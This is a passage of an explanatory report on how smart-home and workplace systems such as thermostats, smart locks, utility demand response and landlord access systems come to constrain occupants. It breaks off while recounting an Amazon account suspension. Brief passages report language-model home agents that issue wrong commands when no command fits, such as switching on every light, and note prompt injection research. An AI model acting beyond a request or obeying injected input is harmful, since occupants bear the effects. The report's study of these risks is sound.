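# Smart homes and workplaces that control their occupants: how it happens and how to prevent it

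## How a building's software comes to act on the people inside

In a smart home, software as well as people can operate the locks, thermostats, lights and cameras. Many workplaces have the same equipment, along with badge readers and programs that assign shifts and tasks. Both are managed environments, meaning places where software senses conditions and controls doors, climate, devices or work assignments. Their occupants are the people who live, work, stay or receive care there, whether or not they own or configured any of the systems. Makers promote these systems for comfort, security and lower energy bills, but the same equipment can also leave occupants cold, monitor them, or lock them in or out, as the example of an ordinary house shows.

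### One thermostat and one front door

A thermostat runs a loop to keep a house at a target temperature, called the set point. Its sensors take readings, and its software estimates what is happening in the house and sends a command to an actuator, which is any device that changes the physical world on command. Here, the actuator is the switch that fires the boiler. Then the sensors take new readings and the loop repeats.

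Much depends on the software's estimate of who is at home. Google's *Learn more about Home/Away Assist* says that Nest products use the location of household members' phones and motion or sound near the devices. The app draws a large zone around the house and is notified only when a phone enters or leaves it. Google's *How Home/Away Assist uses your phone's location* warns that a visit to the neighbours may not count as leaving. Each person can register one phone or tablet. The system therefore still counts people as home if they go out without their registered phone, and it can detect a person who has no registered phone only through motion or sound.

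Motion sensors fill that gap badly. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019) cites earlier measurements in which the infrared sensors in such devices detected occupants 33% of the time and gave false alarms 3% of the time. If somebody is in the house half the time, one detection raises the probability that it is occupied to about 92%, but one reading without motion lowers it only to 41%. Further readings without motion help less than expected, because a person asleep upstairs can go undetected for hours.

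The system reduces all this to one of two states, Home or Away. If the household has chosen that setting, Away switches the thermostat to what Google calls Eco Temperatures, and in that mode it will not start heating early to meet the next scheduled temperature. The thermostat measures the air temperature only where it hangs. *Unmasking the Role of Remote Sensors in Comfort, Energy and Demand Response* (2024) studied houses with extra sensors in other rooms during demand response, when a utility changes customers' electricity use at peak times. Those rooms typically stayed comfortable for 70% longer or 40% shorter than the room with the thermostat. The system also doesn't measure what anyone wants, and relies on the schedule and the set point instead.

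A smart lock on the front door can serve as both a sensor and an actuator in the control loop. 9to5Google (2020) listed a Nest × Yale lock among the devices whose sensors feed Google's presence routines, so using the door can help to turn the heating back on. *Control in Context* (Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "good-night" routine in which one spoken command turns off the porch lights and locks the door. A microphone picks up the phrase, the software matches it to the routine, a motor moves the bolt, and the lock reports that it has closed. None of these steps checks whether a teenager is still out. How much that matters depends on the type of lock and whether she has a key.

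### What picks the command

The simplest control software follows fixed rules, and anyone who can read a rule can work out what it will do. *Understanding automations*, a guide to the widely used home-automation program Home Assistant, splits a rule into a trigger, an optional condition and an action. The trigger is an event (Paulus arrives home), the condition is a test of the situation at that moment (it is after sunset), and the action is what the software then does (turn on the living-room lights). The inputs are short records, each with a device's name, its current state and a few attributes such as brightness.

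A numerical optimiser uses a cost function that puts a price on discomfort, along with inputs such as the indoor temperature, the weather forecast, the hourly price of electricity and an estimate of how fast the building loses heat. Suppose each degree of warmth costs c pence an hour to maintain, and the programmer has set the penalty for leaving the room d degrees below the set point at λd² pence an hour. The program then chooses d to minimise λd² − cd, which gives d = c/(2λ), so for a given heating cost, the programmer's choice of λ determines how cold the room gets. With c at 10 and λ at 5, the room settles one degree below the set point. With λ at 1, it settles five degrees below, so an occupant who asked for 20°C gets 15°C even though no component has failed.

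A language-model agent uses a large language model to choose and issue commands, and its input is text. The sample prompt in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) lists the state of the devices in each room, the range that each setting allows and the methods the model may call, followed by the user's request. In a working building, that list gets long. When Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues tested nine models on the device inventories of a real household and a real office for *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026), the prompt for operating devices averaged 28,122 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model replies with commands, the home software runs them and returns the results, and the model may then issue more. Home Assistant's sample code for developers allows up to ten such rounds per request.

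Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation*, attribute unreliable device control partly to the models' non-determinism, which means the same request can produce different commands. Models also issue commands when no command fits. When Kasnesis and colleagues asked for devices that the building did not have, the models sent 70 commands, 53 of which named a device that was in the building but was not the one requested. In the live trial, someone asked for the living-room lights to come on when the living-room door opened, but that door had no sensor. A configuration that ran entirely on a large hosted model switched on every light in the house, while the cheaper configurations answered that there was no such sensor.

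An agent's input can also include aims that nobody in the house chose. *An Autonomous Agent Framework for Feature-Label Extraction from Device Dialogues* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea, describes AirAgent, which combines sensor readings and "user states" with public health guidelines to run a home's air system.

### Who chose the goal, and who lives with it

Each of these commands results from decisions people made, and some people have more power over it than others. Someone at a manufacturer decided that an empty house should save energy, and someone in the household switched that feature on. The administrator, the person or company whose account can change settings, grant access and remove other users, can switch it off again. Other occupants may have an override, a control that countermands the system at once, such as a dial, a wall switch or the thumb turn on the inside of a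 door. Occupants who have neither administrator access nor an override have to accept what the system does.

Google's Home app builds this ranking into its accounts. *Google Home rolling out Admin and Member access levels* (9to5Google, 2024) dates the two levels to December 2024. Google tells new users that an Admin can "Add and remove other people, including you". A Member gets basic device controls and personal settings, and needs an Admin's permission for anything more, such as editing automations or viewing the lock's history. Children's accounts start with those extra permissions off. Under the older arrangement, as Google described it, members were more equal because each had full control, but any of them could remove all the others. The new levels let a household deny that power to a careless or hostile member, but they give all of it to an Admin, who may be the hostile one.

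The person who installs a device usually becomes its administrator. In *We Just Use What They Give Us*, Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021) call the people who configure a home its pilot users and the others its passenger users. From a survey and interviews, they concluded that this split is common in shared households and that the home comes to reflect the pilot's values. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a study of domestic workers in the UK, cites earlier research to make a similar point, that the person who installs a device generally sets the terms of its use. That person may not live in the home. *Strangers in the Room* (2020) reports concerns about landlords who hold administrator rights over their tenants' devices.

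Physical controls partly offset this, because a wall switch works without an account. Zaidi and colleagues, who surveyed 43 smart-home owners and interviewed eight of them, place controls on a spectrum from the device's own buttons, through the maker's app and cloud service, to a central hub that operates every brand in the house. When routines misfire, owners move back towards the buttons, but some functions have no button. Users cannot set Home or Away on the Nest thermostat itself, according to Google, so a guest without the app who finds the house in Away has to walk around until a sensor detects her.

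An administrator can also give these powers to software. Home Assistant's built-in interface for language models can access only the devices that the household has exposed to it and cannot perform administrative tasks. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* describes a second route, which lets outside apps such as ChatGPT or Claude control a home. Its main connection requires an administrator's account. By default, it offers every set of tools, including one that can "perform any action", and read-only mode is off. Claude asks its user for permission before it uses a tool, but the user may not be the person in the room that the tool affects.

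### Five degrees of constraint

What the system does to an occupant at the end of this chain ranges from an obstacle at the door to a slow change in habits:

1. Being shut in or shut out. The occupant cannot get through a door without someone else's help. A child can unlock the front door with the Google Home app after school, as Google Nest Community advertises; if the phone is flat and there is no key, the child waits on the step.
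2. Being denied a setting. The occupant can ask for a temperature or a light level and the system will not supply it. *Genie* (2016), a 21-month study of office thermostats, mentions wall sliders that move the temperature by at most 1°F in either direction.
3. Access conditional on behaviour. A door, machine or service works only for people who have done what the rule requires. A workshop saw that starts only for staff who have passed the safety course is an example, and a sensible one.
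4. Monitoring backed by penalties. Nothing blocks the occupant, but someone is recording and can make disobedience expensive. A cleaner who works under a kitchen camera may feel unable to object, *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026) notes from earlier studies, because she needs the wage or fears the consequences.
5. Gradual loss of the ability to manage without the system. When the person who set up the thermostat leaves a shared home in the app, the others lose access to it, as Google explains. By then perhaps nobody else remembers how to run the heating by hand.

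Any of these can be done with good intentions. In *Technology paternalism*, a paper on ubiquitous computing (the research vision of processors in everyday objects), Spiekermann and Pallas coined a term for the well-meant version, in which machines act on people autonomously, for their supposed good, and people may be unable to overrule them. One of their examples is the car that beeps until the driver fastens the seat belt, which Nova (2008) retells in *Technology paternalism, ubicomp and the role of exceptions*. The beep is a nuisance, but the car still drives. A car that would not start without the belt would make access conditional on behaviour, for the same well-meant reason.

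### Where a constraint comes from

Suppose a woman wakes in a bedroom at 57°F (14°C). The equipment may be faulty. *Genie* found office thermostats whose set points changed in the middle of the night, and one that logged an impossible change of 12°F. Another person may also have made the room cold on purpose. *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* (2024) summarises work by McKay and Miller on abusers who use temperature, hot water and lighting to exert power over a partner. The system may be working correctly but be set up with a bad goal, such as an energy target that takes priority over the comfort of anyone the sensors miss. Or an outsider may have attacked the system. If a language-model agent runs the heating, the attacker may not need a password. *PromptShield Home* (2026) studies prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes third-party input,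 such as words on a screen or sound from a speaker, for an instruction from the user.

When a landlord or an employer picks the software's aim, it can be hard to tell deliberate use from a badly chosen aim. In deliberate use, someone intends the effect on a particular occupant, whereas a badly chosen aim produces it as a by-product that whoever chose the aim may never have considered and might correct if told.

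The cold feels the same in all four cases, but the remedies are very different. Repairing the thermostat won't stop an abusive partner, for example, and a bad cost function will remain after a password change. To find out which case she is in, the woman needs the device history. Google stores thermostat history for up to two years, but a Member can see it only if an Admin allows it, so an Admin who is causing the cold can also hide the evidence from a Member.

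### What different kinds of evidence can show

Documented incidents are the strongest evidence, though some are poorly supported. CoreyPDX (2023), a user of Google's Nest forum, complained that the thermostat kept going into eco mode, at 57 degrees, even with someone at home. The only evidence for this is the user's own account. The user had set up presence detection but could not tell when the app counted anyone as home, so a wrong inference or a wrong setting could explain the problem equally well. *Genie* is much stronger evidence because it draws on a long run of readings. Manufacturers' manuals show that an Admin can remove a person from a home, but not how often this happens.

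A laboratory demonstration proves that something can happen under conditions the researchers chose. In the pilot scenarios of *PromptShield Home*, a program that never acted would have scored 82% accuracy, because most household situations call for no action. *From Ideal to Real* (2026) used a language model in place of occupants, giving it the time, the sensor readings and the state of the devices, and asking how it would set each device. This is a good way to test a system with varied commands and expose flaws, but it cannot establish what real families do. The live trial by Kasnesis and colleagues falls between a laboratory demonstration and a real incident, because the house and lights were real but the requests were test cases.

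Researchers sometimes propose scenarios to make an argument. In *Disappearing Computers Everywhere*, Bohn, Coroamă and colleagues imagined a car that keeps its doors shut because the driver has stopped in a no-parking zone, even outside a hospital entrance in an emergency. They used it to argue for a manual override. Their argument holds whether or not anyone builds such a car, but it does not show how likely one is. Fiction can work through a mechanism in just as much detail, but its author also controls the outcome, so a story about a house that locks its owner in does not count as a real case.

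## Doors and devices that fail when power, software or networks fail

An electronic lock's behaviour when it loses power or its connection depends on how it holds the door. Houses mostly have motorised deadbolts, while offices and apartment blocks more often use electric strikes or electromagnetic locks.

### How the locks work

A motorised deadbolt is an ordinary bolt with a battery-powered motor attached. A keypad or an app starts the motor, and a thumb turn on the inside moves the same bolt by hand. If the battery goes flat, the bolt stays where it was, which can leave the door either locked or unlocked.

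Google's *Troubleshoot Nest × Yale Lock locking or unlocking problems* lists possible faults in one such lock. If the batteries die, neither the keypad nor the app works, but someone outside can hold a 9-volt battery against the lock to power it long enough to get in. Both also fail if the bolt jams, and a software update disables them for a few minutes. Losing Wi-Fi disables only the app. In each case, Google advises anyone inside to use the thumb turn.

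That advice assumes the thumb turn will move. In Security Sales & Integration's *Smart Lock Lessons from the Field* (2025), New York locksmith Roman Pidnebennyi describes testing a lock on a service call that worked perfectly from the app, though its key would hardly turn. The door frame had warped, so the bolt rubbed against it, and only the motor was strong enough to force the bolt through. He lists stiff or dead thumb turns among the common problems with app-controlled locks, so a household that always uses the app could lose its manual override without noticing.

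An electric strike replaces the metal plate in the door frame that the latch closes into. Its moving part is a spring-loaded keeper, according to *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure* (2012) from iDigHardware, a trade website on door hardware and building codes. When the card reader accepts a card, the keeper gives way and the door opens with the latch still extended. Someone leaving turns the lever, which pulls the latch back, so the door opens whether or not the keeper is locked.

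An electromagnetic lock holds a door shut by running current through a magnet on the frame, which grips a steel plate on the door. It has no latch for a lever to pull back, so people inside need a device that cuts the current to let them out, such as a motion sensor above the door or a switch in the handle.

When the power fails, a fail-safe lock unlocks, while a fail-secure lock stays locked from the outside. Electric strikes come in both versions, but magnetic locks are always fail-safe. iDigHardware reports that fail-secure products are more common, because few owners want a power cut to unlock the building. *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, also describes fail-secure strikes as typical. Electric strikes on fire doors must be fail-secure, because the latch has to keep the door closed against the fire.

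The terms "fail-secure" and "fail-safe" are misleading about the risk of being trapped inside. With most fail-secure locks, a person inside can still turn the lever and leave during a power cut, but a fail-safe magnetic lock can trap them if the sensor or exit switch stops working while the power is on.

### Locked out

Getting through a door with a smart lock usually depends on the electronics, so a single fault can lock out anyone without a key. On 7 August 2017 LockState, which made keypad locks that owners could manage over the internet, sent software meant for another model to its 6000i locks. Threatpost's *Smart locks bricked by bad update* (2017) reports that the locks then failed to reconnect to the company's web service, so LockState could not repair them remotely. According to Graham Cluley's *Hundreds of 'smart' locks bricked by flubbed remote update*, LockState kept the access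 codes on its own servers, so a lock without a connection could not accept one. The Nest × Yale keypad, by contrast, can keep working when the Wi-Fi fails.

LockState told Threatpost that the update had affected more than 500 customers, including about 200 Airbnb customers. Vogeler's *500 Smart Locks Fail After IoT Update* puts the number of devices at about 500, but its statement that the software locked out hundreds of homeowners is probably too strong. The locks came with physical keys, which still worked, and LockState described some of the damaged locks as unable to lock. The update caused serious trouble mainly for Airbnb hosts, who had given their guests a code and now had to get a key to them.

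Routine updates can also lock people out, on a smaller scale. Pidnebennyi found that one lock had updated itself at 3:12 a.m. and wiped its Wi-Fi settings. The lock still showed a green light, and its locked-out user blamed the phone. An update to another lock had shortened its automatic locking delay from 30 seconds to 10, and the door locked behind a client who was taking out the rubbish.

A lockout can become dangerous when a door has no mechanical key. Hudson Valley Post's *Hudson Valley Luxury Apartment Residents Locked Out In Sub-Zero Cold* describes at least five lockouts in less than a week at a New York State apartment complex where an electronic fob is the only way in. One happened at about 5 a.m., when the temperature was near 5°F (−15°C), and the resident waited almost an hour for a response. Another happened at close to −7°F (−22°C).

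The outlet suggests that cold may have weakened the fobs' batteries or affected the readers. But staff solved the problem by resetting or reprogramming the fobs from office computers, which would not revive a flat battery. The cause remains uncertain because the report relies on residents' accounts and does not name the building. It is clearer that people had no other way in, which would have left them outside whatever the cause.

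A network failure can lock out the staff who need to repair it. On 4 October 2021, a maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another and from the internet, after a bug had stopped an audit tool from blocking it. Fox Business' *Facebook employees' badges not allowing them in buildings amid outage* reports that employees told the New York Times their badges no longer opened the buildings and security engineers could not reach the server areas. OPB's *Facebook, WhatsApp, Instagram suffer worldwide outage* (2021) mentions similar reports from the company's campus in Menlo Park, California.

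In its own explanation, Facebook (2021) confirmed that engineers had to go to the data centres in person and that getting them inside took extra time because the sites are designed to be hard to enter. It did not mention badges, so the evidence for the badge failures comes from staff accounts reported in the press. If those accounts are right, some of the people sent to restore the network needed it to open the doors. Facebook judged that its strict security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. None of these reports describes anyone being unable to get out.

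### Beds that stopped taking orders

A lost connection can also leave a device stuck on one setting. At about 3 a.m. Eastern time on 20 October 2025, a large group of Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres went offline. Eight Sleep's beds, which heat or cool the mattress and can raise the sleeper into a sitting position, depended on them. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People's $2,700 Smartbeds* reports that some beds stayed on full heat and others would not recline, and one woman unplugged hers.

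Pulling the plug was a crude override, because it turned off the whole bed when she had lost only the ability to adjust it. Eight Sleep's chief executive, Matteo Franceschetti, apologised publicly and promised to make the product outage-proof. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025), the company began sending out an "outage mode" one day after the failure so that the app could still communicate with the bed. The speed of the fix suggests that Eight Sleep had designed the beds to use a distant server for basic controls that never needed one.

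### Locked in

A failed motor shuts someone in only if the manual release fails too, because the inside of a door normally has a release that works without the motor. Suppose the motor fails on one day in 1,000 and the release, a thumb turn, independently fails on one day in 10,000. Both would fail on the same day about once in 10 million days. But if the motor and the thumb turn move the bolt through the same part, a break in that part stops both, and the odds can rise to as much as one day in 1,000. Neglect also raises the odds, because a thumb turn that seizes in March and isn't repaired will still be stuck when the motor fails in June.

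Android Authority's *I have a new smart home fear* (2026) describes a lock failure at a rental property where the writer was staying. The lock used a temporary PIN, which became useless when the lock's motor could no longer grip the deadbolt. Turning the catch on the inside did not open the door either. The owner took more than 24 hours to deal with the problem, and the guests got out only because they were on the ground floor.

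This is a single first-person account, and the writer did not say which lock it was, so we can't check whether the catch and the motor shared a part. The account is still specific about what failed. It also shows how few options a short-stay guest has, since the writer could do little except keep contacting the owner.

A lock that needed a passcode or an app to open from the inside would also trap people whenever the keypad or network failed. If the sensor on a magnetic lock failed and there was no exit button, the door would stay locked until someone cut the lock's power. A double-cylinder lock, which takes a key on both sides, can trap people without any electronics. iDigHardware warns against putting one on an exit door unless the local code specifically allows it.

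### The Austrian hotel and the hurricane stories

In January 2017 The Local, an English-language news site in Austria, wrongly reported that hackers had locked guests in their rooms at the Romantik Seehotel Jägerwirt. This is the best-known story of a building electronically imprisoning its guests. The hackers had infected the hotel's computers with ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, and the managers paid €1,500 in Bitcoin.

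The Local soon withdrew the claim that the attack had locked guests in, according to IBTimes UK's *Hacked off Austrian hotel boss denies claim ransomware left guests locked out*. It then said that guests could leave but could not get back into their rooms. The hotel's managing director, Christoph Brandstätter, denied that too, saying "nobody was locked in or out". He said that the hotel could not make new key cards for one day because the attack had encrypted the computers that issued them, and that the guests hardly noticed.

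Brandstätter's claim that guests who already had cards could still enter their rooms fits how the locks worked, because a lock that has to operate through a power failure can't depend on the front-desk computer each time a guest uses a card. New arrivals would still have had a problem, since the hotel could not issue them cards. Brandstätter had an obvious interest in playing down the incident, so whether guests could re-enter their rooms is less settled than whether they were locked in. Fortune's *Hackers hijack hotel's smart locks* (2017) repeats that the attack kept guests from entering their rooms, but also reports his statement that fire codes require hotel locks to open from the inside even when the system fails.

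The claims about natural disasters have much less evidence behind them. Hansen writes in *How Smart Homes Could Trap You During a Natural Disaster* that hurricane survivors have reported being shut inside by systems that defaulted to a "secure" mode, and that people fleeing wildfires met similar barriers. For these claims, the article names no survivor, storm, town or product and cites no report. Such cases may exist, but the article doesn't give enough detail to trace them.

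The mechanisms in the article don't fit the claim well either. Hansen describes backup batteries that run down within 72 hours and emergency keyholes that jam from neglect. Both faults keep people out of a house, whereas someone inside would use the thumb turn. The article also describes systems that seal the doors when they detect smoke or flooding, again without naming one. Its most plausible example is the garage, where the resident has to find and pull an emergency cord to open a powered door by hand. A person who has never tried this might well fail during an evacuation.

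### What fire codes require

Electronic locks seldom trap anyone, mainly because of the fire codes that Brandstätter appeals to. The International Building Code is a model text that American states and cities adopt, often with changes. Its section on doors, which *2021 IBC Key Operated Locks* (2021) reproduces, requires that people be able to open an exit door from the inside "without the use of a key or special knowledge or effort". One motion has to release every latch and lock on the door. There are exceptions, including for places of detention.

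iDigHardware explains that this general rule covers most doors with card readers. The card reader controls who comes in, but anyone can get out by using the lever or push bar, whatever the access system is doing. An exit that needed a PIN would break the rule, because a PIN is special knowledge.

Magnetic locks have separate rules because they have no latch for a lever to release. New York City's *Delayed egress locking systems* and the sections that follow it set out the city's rules. On doors where a sensor releases the lock, the door must unlock if the sensor or the lock loses power, or if the fire alarm or sprinklers activate. A button marked "PUSH TO EXIT" must be within five feet of the door. Pressing it must cut the lock's power directly, without going through any other electronics, so a crashed controller cannot keep the door locked. The door must then stay unlocked for at least 30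 seconds.

The model code has since become stricter. iDigHardware's *What's Next? 2024 IBC Changes* (2022) reports that the 2024 edition no longer allows sensor-released magnetic locks on doors that must have panic hardware, the push bars that open a door when pressed.

The codes also allow some exits to open after a delay, which can help a shop slow down a thief or a nursery catch a wandering child. Under the rules in iDigHardware's *Decoded* (2026), pushing the door with no more than 15 pounds of force (67 newtons) for up to three seconds must start a timer and sound an alarm. The lock must then release within 15 seconds, or 30 if the local authority approves, so the longest wait from the first push is about 18 seconds, or 33 with approval. A sign on the door must explain the delay.

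Once the timer has started, nothing may cancel it. The door must also open immediately when the fire alarm or sprinkler system activates or the power fails. The building needs sprinklers or automatic smoke or heat detection throughout, and many places where crowds gather may not use these locks. Different rules apply to locked care units, where a door may stay shut indefinitely.

The rules for delayed-exit locks may still leave people waiting at a door during a power cut or a fire. The model codes do not directly address whether these locks may have a backup battery, which could keep the delay running after mains power fails. iDigHardware notes that the recommended industry practice is to use one standby supply shared with the fire alarm rather than a battery for the locks alone. A reader's comment under the same article points out that a manual fire-alarm handle does not have to release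 these locks, since a shoplifter could pull it. On that reading, a person who sees a fire before any detector or sprinkler responds still has to wait out the timer.

After the door releases, it must stay openable until someone resets the delay by hand. One older American code let the lock re-arm itself once the door had been closed for 30 seconds. The official commentary on the current code, which does not have the force of law, rules out resetting the delay from a control room, but iDigHardware's *WWYD?* (2026) reports that some local officials accept a remote reset after a guard has checked a camera. The code's 2027 edition changes the wording slightly but keeps the 15- and 30-second limits and the manual reset. In August 2026, the International Code Council's *2027 International Codes Add Provisions to Accelerate Off-Site Construction* (2026) listed that edition for publication later in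 the year.

The manual reset has its own drawbacks. A commenter on its use in hospitals writes that the alarms disturb patients, that most clinical staff don't carry the key, and that staff sometimes disable the locks unofficially. Disabling the delay is harmless to an occupant trying to leave, but it may endanger a patient whom staff meant to keep from wandering off.

Building codes do not cover cars, but powered car doors raise the same design problem in a harsher form. An inside handle that is only a switch for an electric latch does not work without power, whereas a magnetic lock releases when the power fails. If a crash cuts the power, passengers have to find and use a separate mechanical release to open the door.

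## Utilities, landlords and vendors who keep control of the devices

An occupant can also lose control of equipment that works properly, because an outside company can still send it commands. The company may run the cloud account that connects the app to the device, hold a credential that opens the lock, or have a contract that lets it change a setting. It may also be able to rewrite the device's software. LockState's faulty update was an accident, but a maker can also use an update to remove a function on purpose.

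### How a utility reaches the thermostat

Demand response depends on linking a customer's utility account to their thermostat account. To join the American utility Xcel Energy's AC Rewards programme in Minnesota, customers need both their Xcel account details and their login for the thermostat maker's service, according to Xcel Energy's *Program FAQs*. The utility or its contractor can then announce an "event" on a hot afternoon, and the thermostat raises its set point so that the air conditioner runs less. Under the terms in OATI's *Smart Thermostats*, customers of another utility, United Power, agree that this will happen "without any manual intervention by You".

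The dial on an old thermostat was part of the circuit that switched the air conditioner on. On a smart thermostat, the dial or touchscreen sends input to software, so it works as an override only while the software is set to accept that input.

Disconnecting a thermostat from Wi-Fi can partly prevent remote control. The Center for Energy and Environment's *Smart Thermostat Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) explains that a thermostat without Wi-Fi keeps running its own schedule and accepts changes only at the device. Disconnecting it before an event blocks the command, but disconnecting it afterwards might leave the new set point in place.

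The contracts are harder to follow than the technology, and a customer who reads all of them at enrolment still can't be sure what the utility will be able to do two summers later. Colorado Springs Utilities' *PROGRAM TERMS AND CONDITIONS* binds each participant to the programme's own terms, the utility's tariffs and the device provider's terms. OATI can update its terms, and United Power can change its programme's incentives.

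### Xcel Energy's lockout of 30 August 2022

In Colorado, Xcel Energy paid customers $100 to join AC Rewards and $25 for each year they stayed. According to an evaluation by the consultancy Guidehouse, attached to Xcel's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022), the company called 15 events in the summer of 2020, each lasting four or six hours between 2 p.m. and 8 p.m. on a working day. It cooled the homes for two hours before each event and then raised the set point by 4°F (about 2°C). Customers could opt out by changing the temperature on the thermostat.

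On 30 August 2022, with temperatures in the 90s Fahrenheit (above 32°C), the 750-megawatt coal unit Comanche 3 failed in Pueblo, and Xcel again raised the set points on households' thermostats. This time it gave no warning and did not let households override the change. CPR News (2022) reports that the company had adjusted thermostats 35 times in the programme's six years and had previously allowed overrides each time.

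Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's home in Arvada. The thermostat displayed a message that the temperature was locked because of an energy emergency. He had overridden such messages before, but this time the set point stayed locked at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C) for hours.

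Some customers wrote on social media that their homes had reached 88°F (31°C). The lock Talarico described can't explain that by itself, because a thermostat set to 79°F turns the cooling on well before 88°F. Those homes may have had higher set points, weak air conditioners or hot rooms far from the thermostat.

Some of the complaints may also have come from people in a different Xcel programme. Lisa Bledsoe's home in Greeley reached 80°F that afternoon, and she paid $99 for a technician, who found nothing wrong. Denver7 later reported that she was not in AC Rewards. A decade earlier she had joined Saver's Switch, which turns the air conditioner itself off and on. The 88°F readings are customers' claims, which nobody seems to have checked.

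The figure of 22,000 is probably both the number of customers enrolled in the Colorado programme and the number locked out, though reports also differ on which it is. Xcel confirmed to Denver7 that 22,000 enrolled customers were locked out, and WPXI gives 22,000 as the programme's membership. The larger figure of 45,600 in KNSI (2022) covers enrolment across the country.

Earlier enrolment figures are consistent with this interpretation. The Colorado programme had just over 12,000 devices in August 2020, and Xcel Energy's *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022) reports more than 6,300 new participants in the first nine months of 2022. Xcel therefore seems to have sent the lock to every Colorado participant.

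Probably fewer than 22,000 people tried to change the temperature and failed, since many would have been at work and offline thermostats could not have received the command. But participants in Guidehouse's survey had about three people at home in summer, so the lock may have covered the homes of some 66,000 people.

At least one customer, Thomas Nunley, told Denver7 that his thermostat had locked even though he had never joined the programme or received any reward. Perhaps someone else in the household had enrolled it, or Xcel's records were wrong. Nunley said he had waited more than a week for a supervisor to call him back.

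### Was the lock worth it?

Xcel's defence was that customers had joined the programme voluntarily and accepted payment. Emmett Romine, a vice president, called the event "a bit uncomfortable for a short period of time" but very helpful to everyone. His point about the grid was reasonable, since a blackout would have turned off every air conditioner in the affected area, including those of people who had never joined. Another vice president, Hollie Velasquez Horvath, told CPR News that Comanche 3 had gone down too quickly for the company to give notice. That explains the lack of warning, but Xcel could have let customers keep their override even without giving notice.

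How much the missing override helped the grid depends on how many people would have used it. After three events in 2020, Guidehouse asked participants whether an event had taken place and whether they had opted out. Of the 220 who answered, 97 knew about the event, and 44% of those said they had opted out. That is about 20% of the 220, assuming nobody opted out without noticing the event.

These are people's own reports, not thermostat records, and they can be wrong. When Guidehouse sent a similar survey on a day without an event, 13 of 83 people said there had been one. The 44% is also probably too high for participants in general, because most of those who opted out had noticed the event when their homes warmed up, and people who feel hot have more reason to opt out. But a heat wave could have raised the rate again.

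If each of the 22,000 thermostats had saved one kilowatt on average, together they would have saved 22 megawatts, or about 3% of Comanche 3's capacity. If 20% of households had overridden the change, the saving would have fallen by 4.4 megawatts, and at 44% it would have fallen by 9.7. By this rough estimate, blocking overrides gained Xcel about 1% of the capacity that had failed. Utilities in an emergency combine small savings from many places, so even this might have helped slightly, but it is a small gain for leaving thousands of households unable to adjust their thermostats if someone felt ill.

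Xcel could have limited that risk with a temperature threshold, which would presumably have ended the event in any home that became too hot. Guidehouse suggested in its September 2021 report that the company consider one if the programme didn't already have it. In an April 2022 notice, Xcel promised to analyse set points and temperature thresholds further that year, and the lockout came less than five months later.

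### What Xcel changed

Romine agreed with Denver7 that customers needed better notice, but said Xcel might call more events if the heat continued. In the AC Rewards entry of its November 2022 update, Xcel reported new participants and the arrival of Google's Nest thermostats but did not mention the lockout.

On its more recent enrolment page, Xcel Energy tells customers that they "stay in complete control" and can opt out of any event at any time. On the page for its own version of the programme, Google also promises Xcel customers that they "will always remain in control". WPXI reports that in 2022 Xcel already let customers opt out at any time, except in rare system emergencies, so these general promises don't establish that Xcel has given up the exception.

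On 7 August 2025, during another hot spell, Xcel Energy (2025) asked its Colorado customers to set their thermostats to 78°F or higher from 3 p.m. to 10 p.m. This was a request, whereas Xcel had earlier locked Talarico's thermostat at close to that temperature.

Other Colorado utilities don't lock customers out of their devices, at least on paper. Efficiency Works (2026) describes a programme in Estes Park, Fort Collins, Longmont and Loveland that lets participants override a change at any time. It pays them $50 for joining and $25 a year if they meet its participation requirements. A household that overrides too often may lose the $25, but it can still cool the house.

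### Landlords and the front door

In rented housing the landlord usually chooses the lock. If the lock is electronic, the landlord or managing agent is normally its administrator and issues the credentials (the codes, fobs or phone keys that open it). The administrator can give a plumber a code for one morning or cancel a tenant's fob, and can usually see which credential opened the door and when. A landlord with a spare metal key can also get in, but has to go to the building to use it, has to change the lock to shut a tenant out, and gets no record from the key of when the tenant comes home.

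Many apartment locks work offline to save battery power and money, so until recently staff often had to visit the door to load a credential before the lock's first use or to revive the lock. In June 2026, DOOR (2026), which sells access systems to landlords, announced a device called Scout that makes these visits unnecessary. A property manager can use it to remotely load a credential before a tenant moves in or unlock the door for a repair.

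In a lockout like those in New York State, a remote command could help residents by opening the door within seconds. But the same command also works while a tenant is asleep, and DOOR describes no step in which the resident approves it. Tenancy law governs when a landlord may enter, but it does not physically prevent a landlord from unlocking the door at other times.

Scout also contains sensors that warn of leaks, smoke, carbon monoxide and freezing rooms. DOOR promises that in an occupied apartment, staff will receive only alerts about safety and damage to the property, while information about comfort and air quality "stays with the resident". This limit is useful, and processing the readings on the device makes it easier to keep. But it restricts only what the landlord sees, not what the device measures, since Scout has to measure a room's temperature to warn that it is close to freezing.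 A later software update could let the landlord see more of these readings without anyone visiting the apartment.

The promise doesn't cover the lock. A landlord could learn far more about a tenant's life from a record of each time the front door opened than from the humidity in the bathroom, and DOOR gives no rule for who may see such a record or for how long. One of its executives says that Scout devices across a property give operators "a single live picture". That may mean only a map of leaks and cold rooms, but a resident would have to trust the company on that.

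DOOR's announcement is sales material aimed at landlords, so it shows what the company offers them but is poor evidence of how they use it. According to Parks Associates research cited in the announcement, connected access and smart-home systems save about $80,000 a year per building. That gives owners a strong reason to install such systems even if no tenant asks for one.

### A suspended account

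A vendor can disable part of a home just by closing the account its devices depend on. Brandon Jackson, a Microsoft engineer, controlled his house mainly through Amazon's Echo speakers and their voice assistant, Alexa. Fox Business' *Amazon customer claims company locked him out of smart home devices* reports his claim that he lost access to his Amazon devices from 25 to 31 May 2023, after a delivery driver accused him of using a racial slur.

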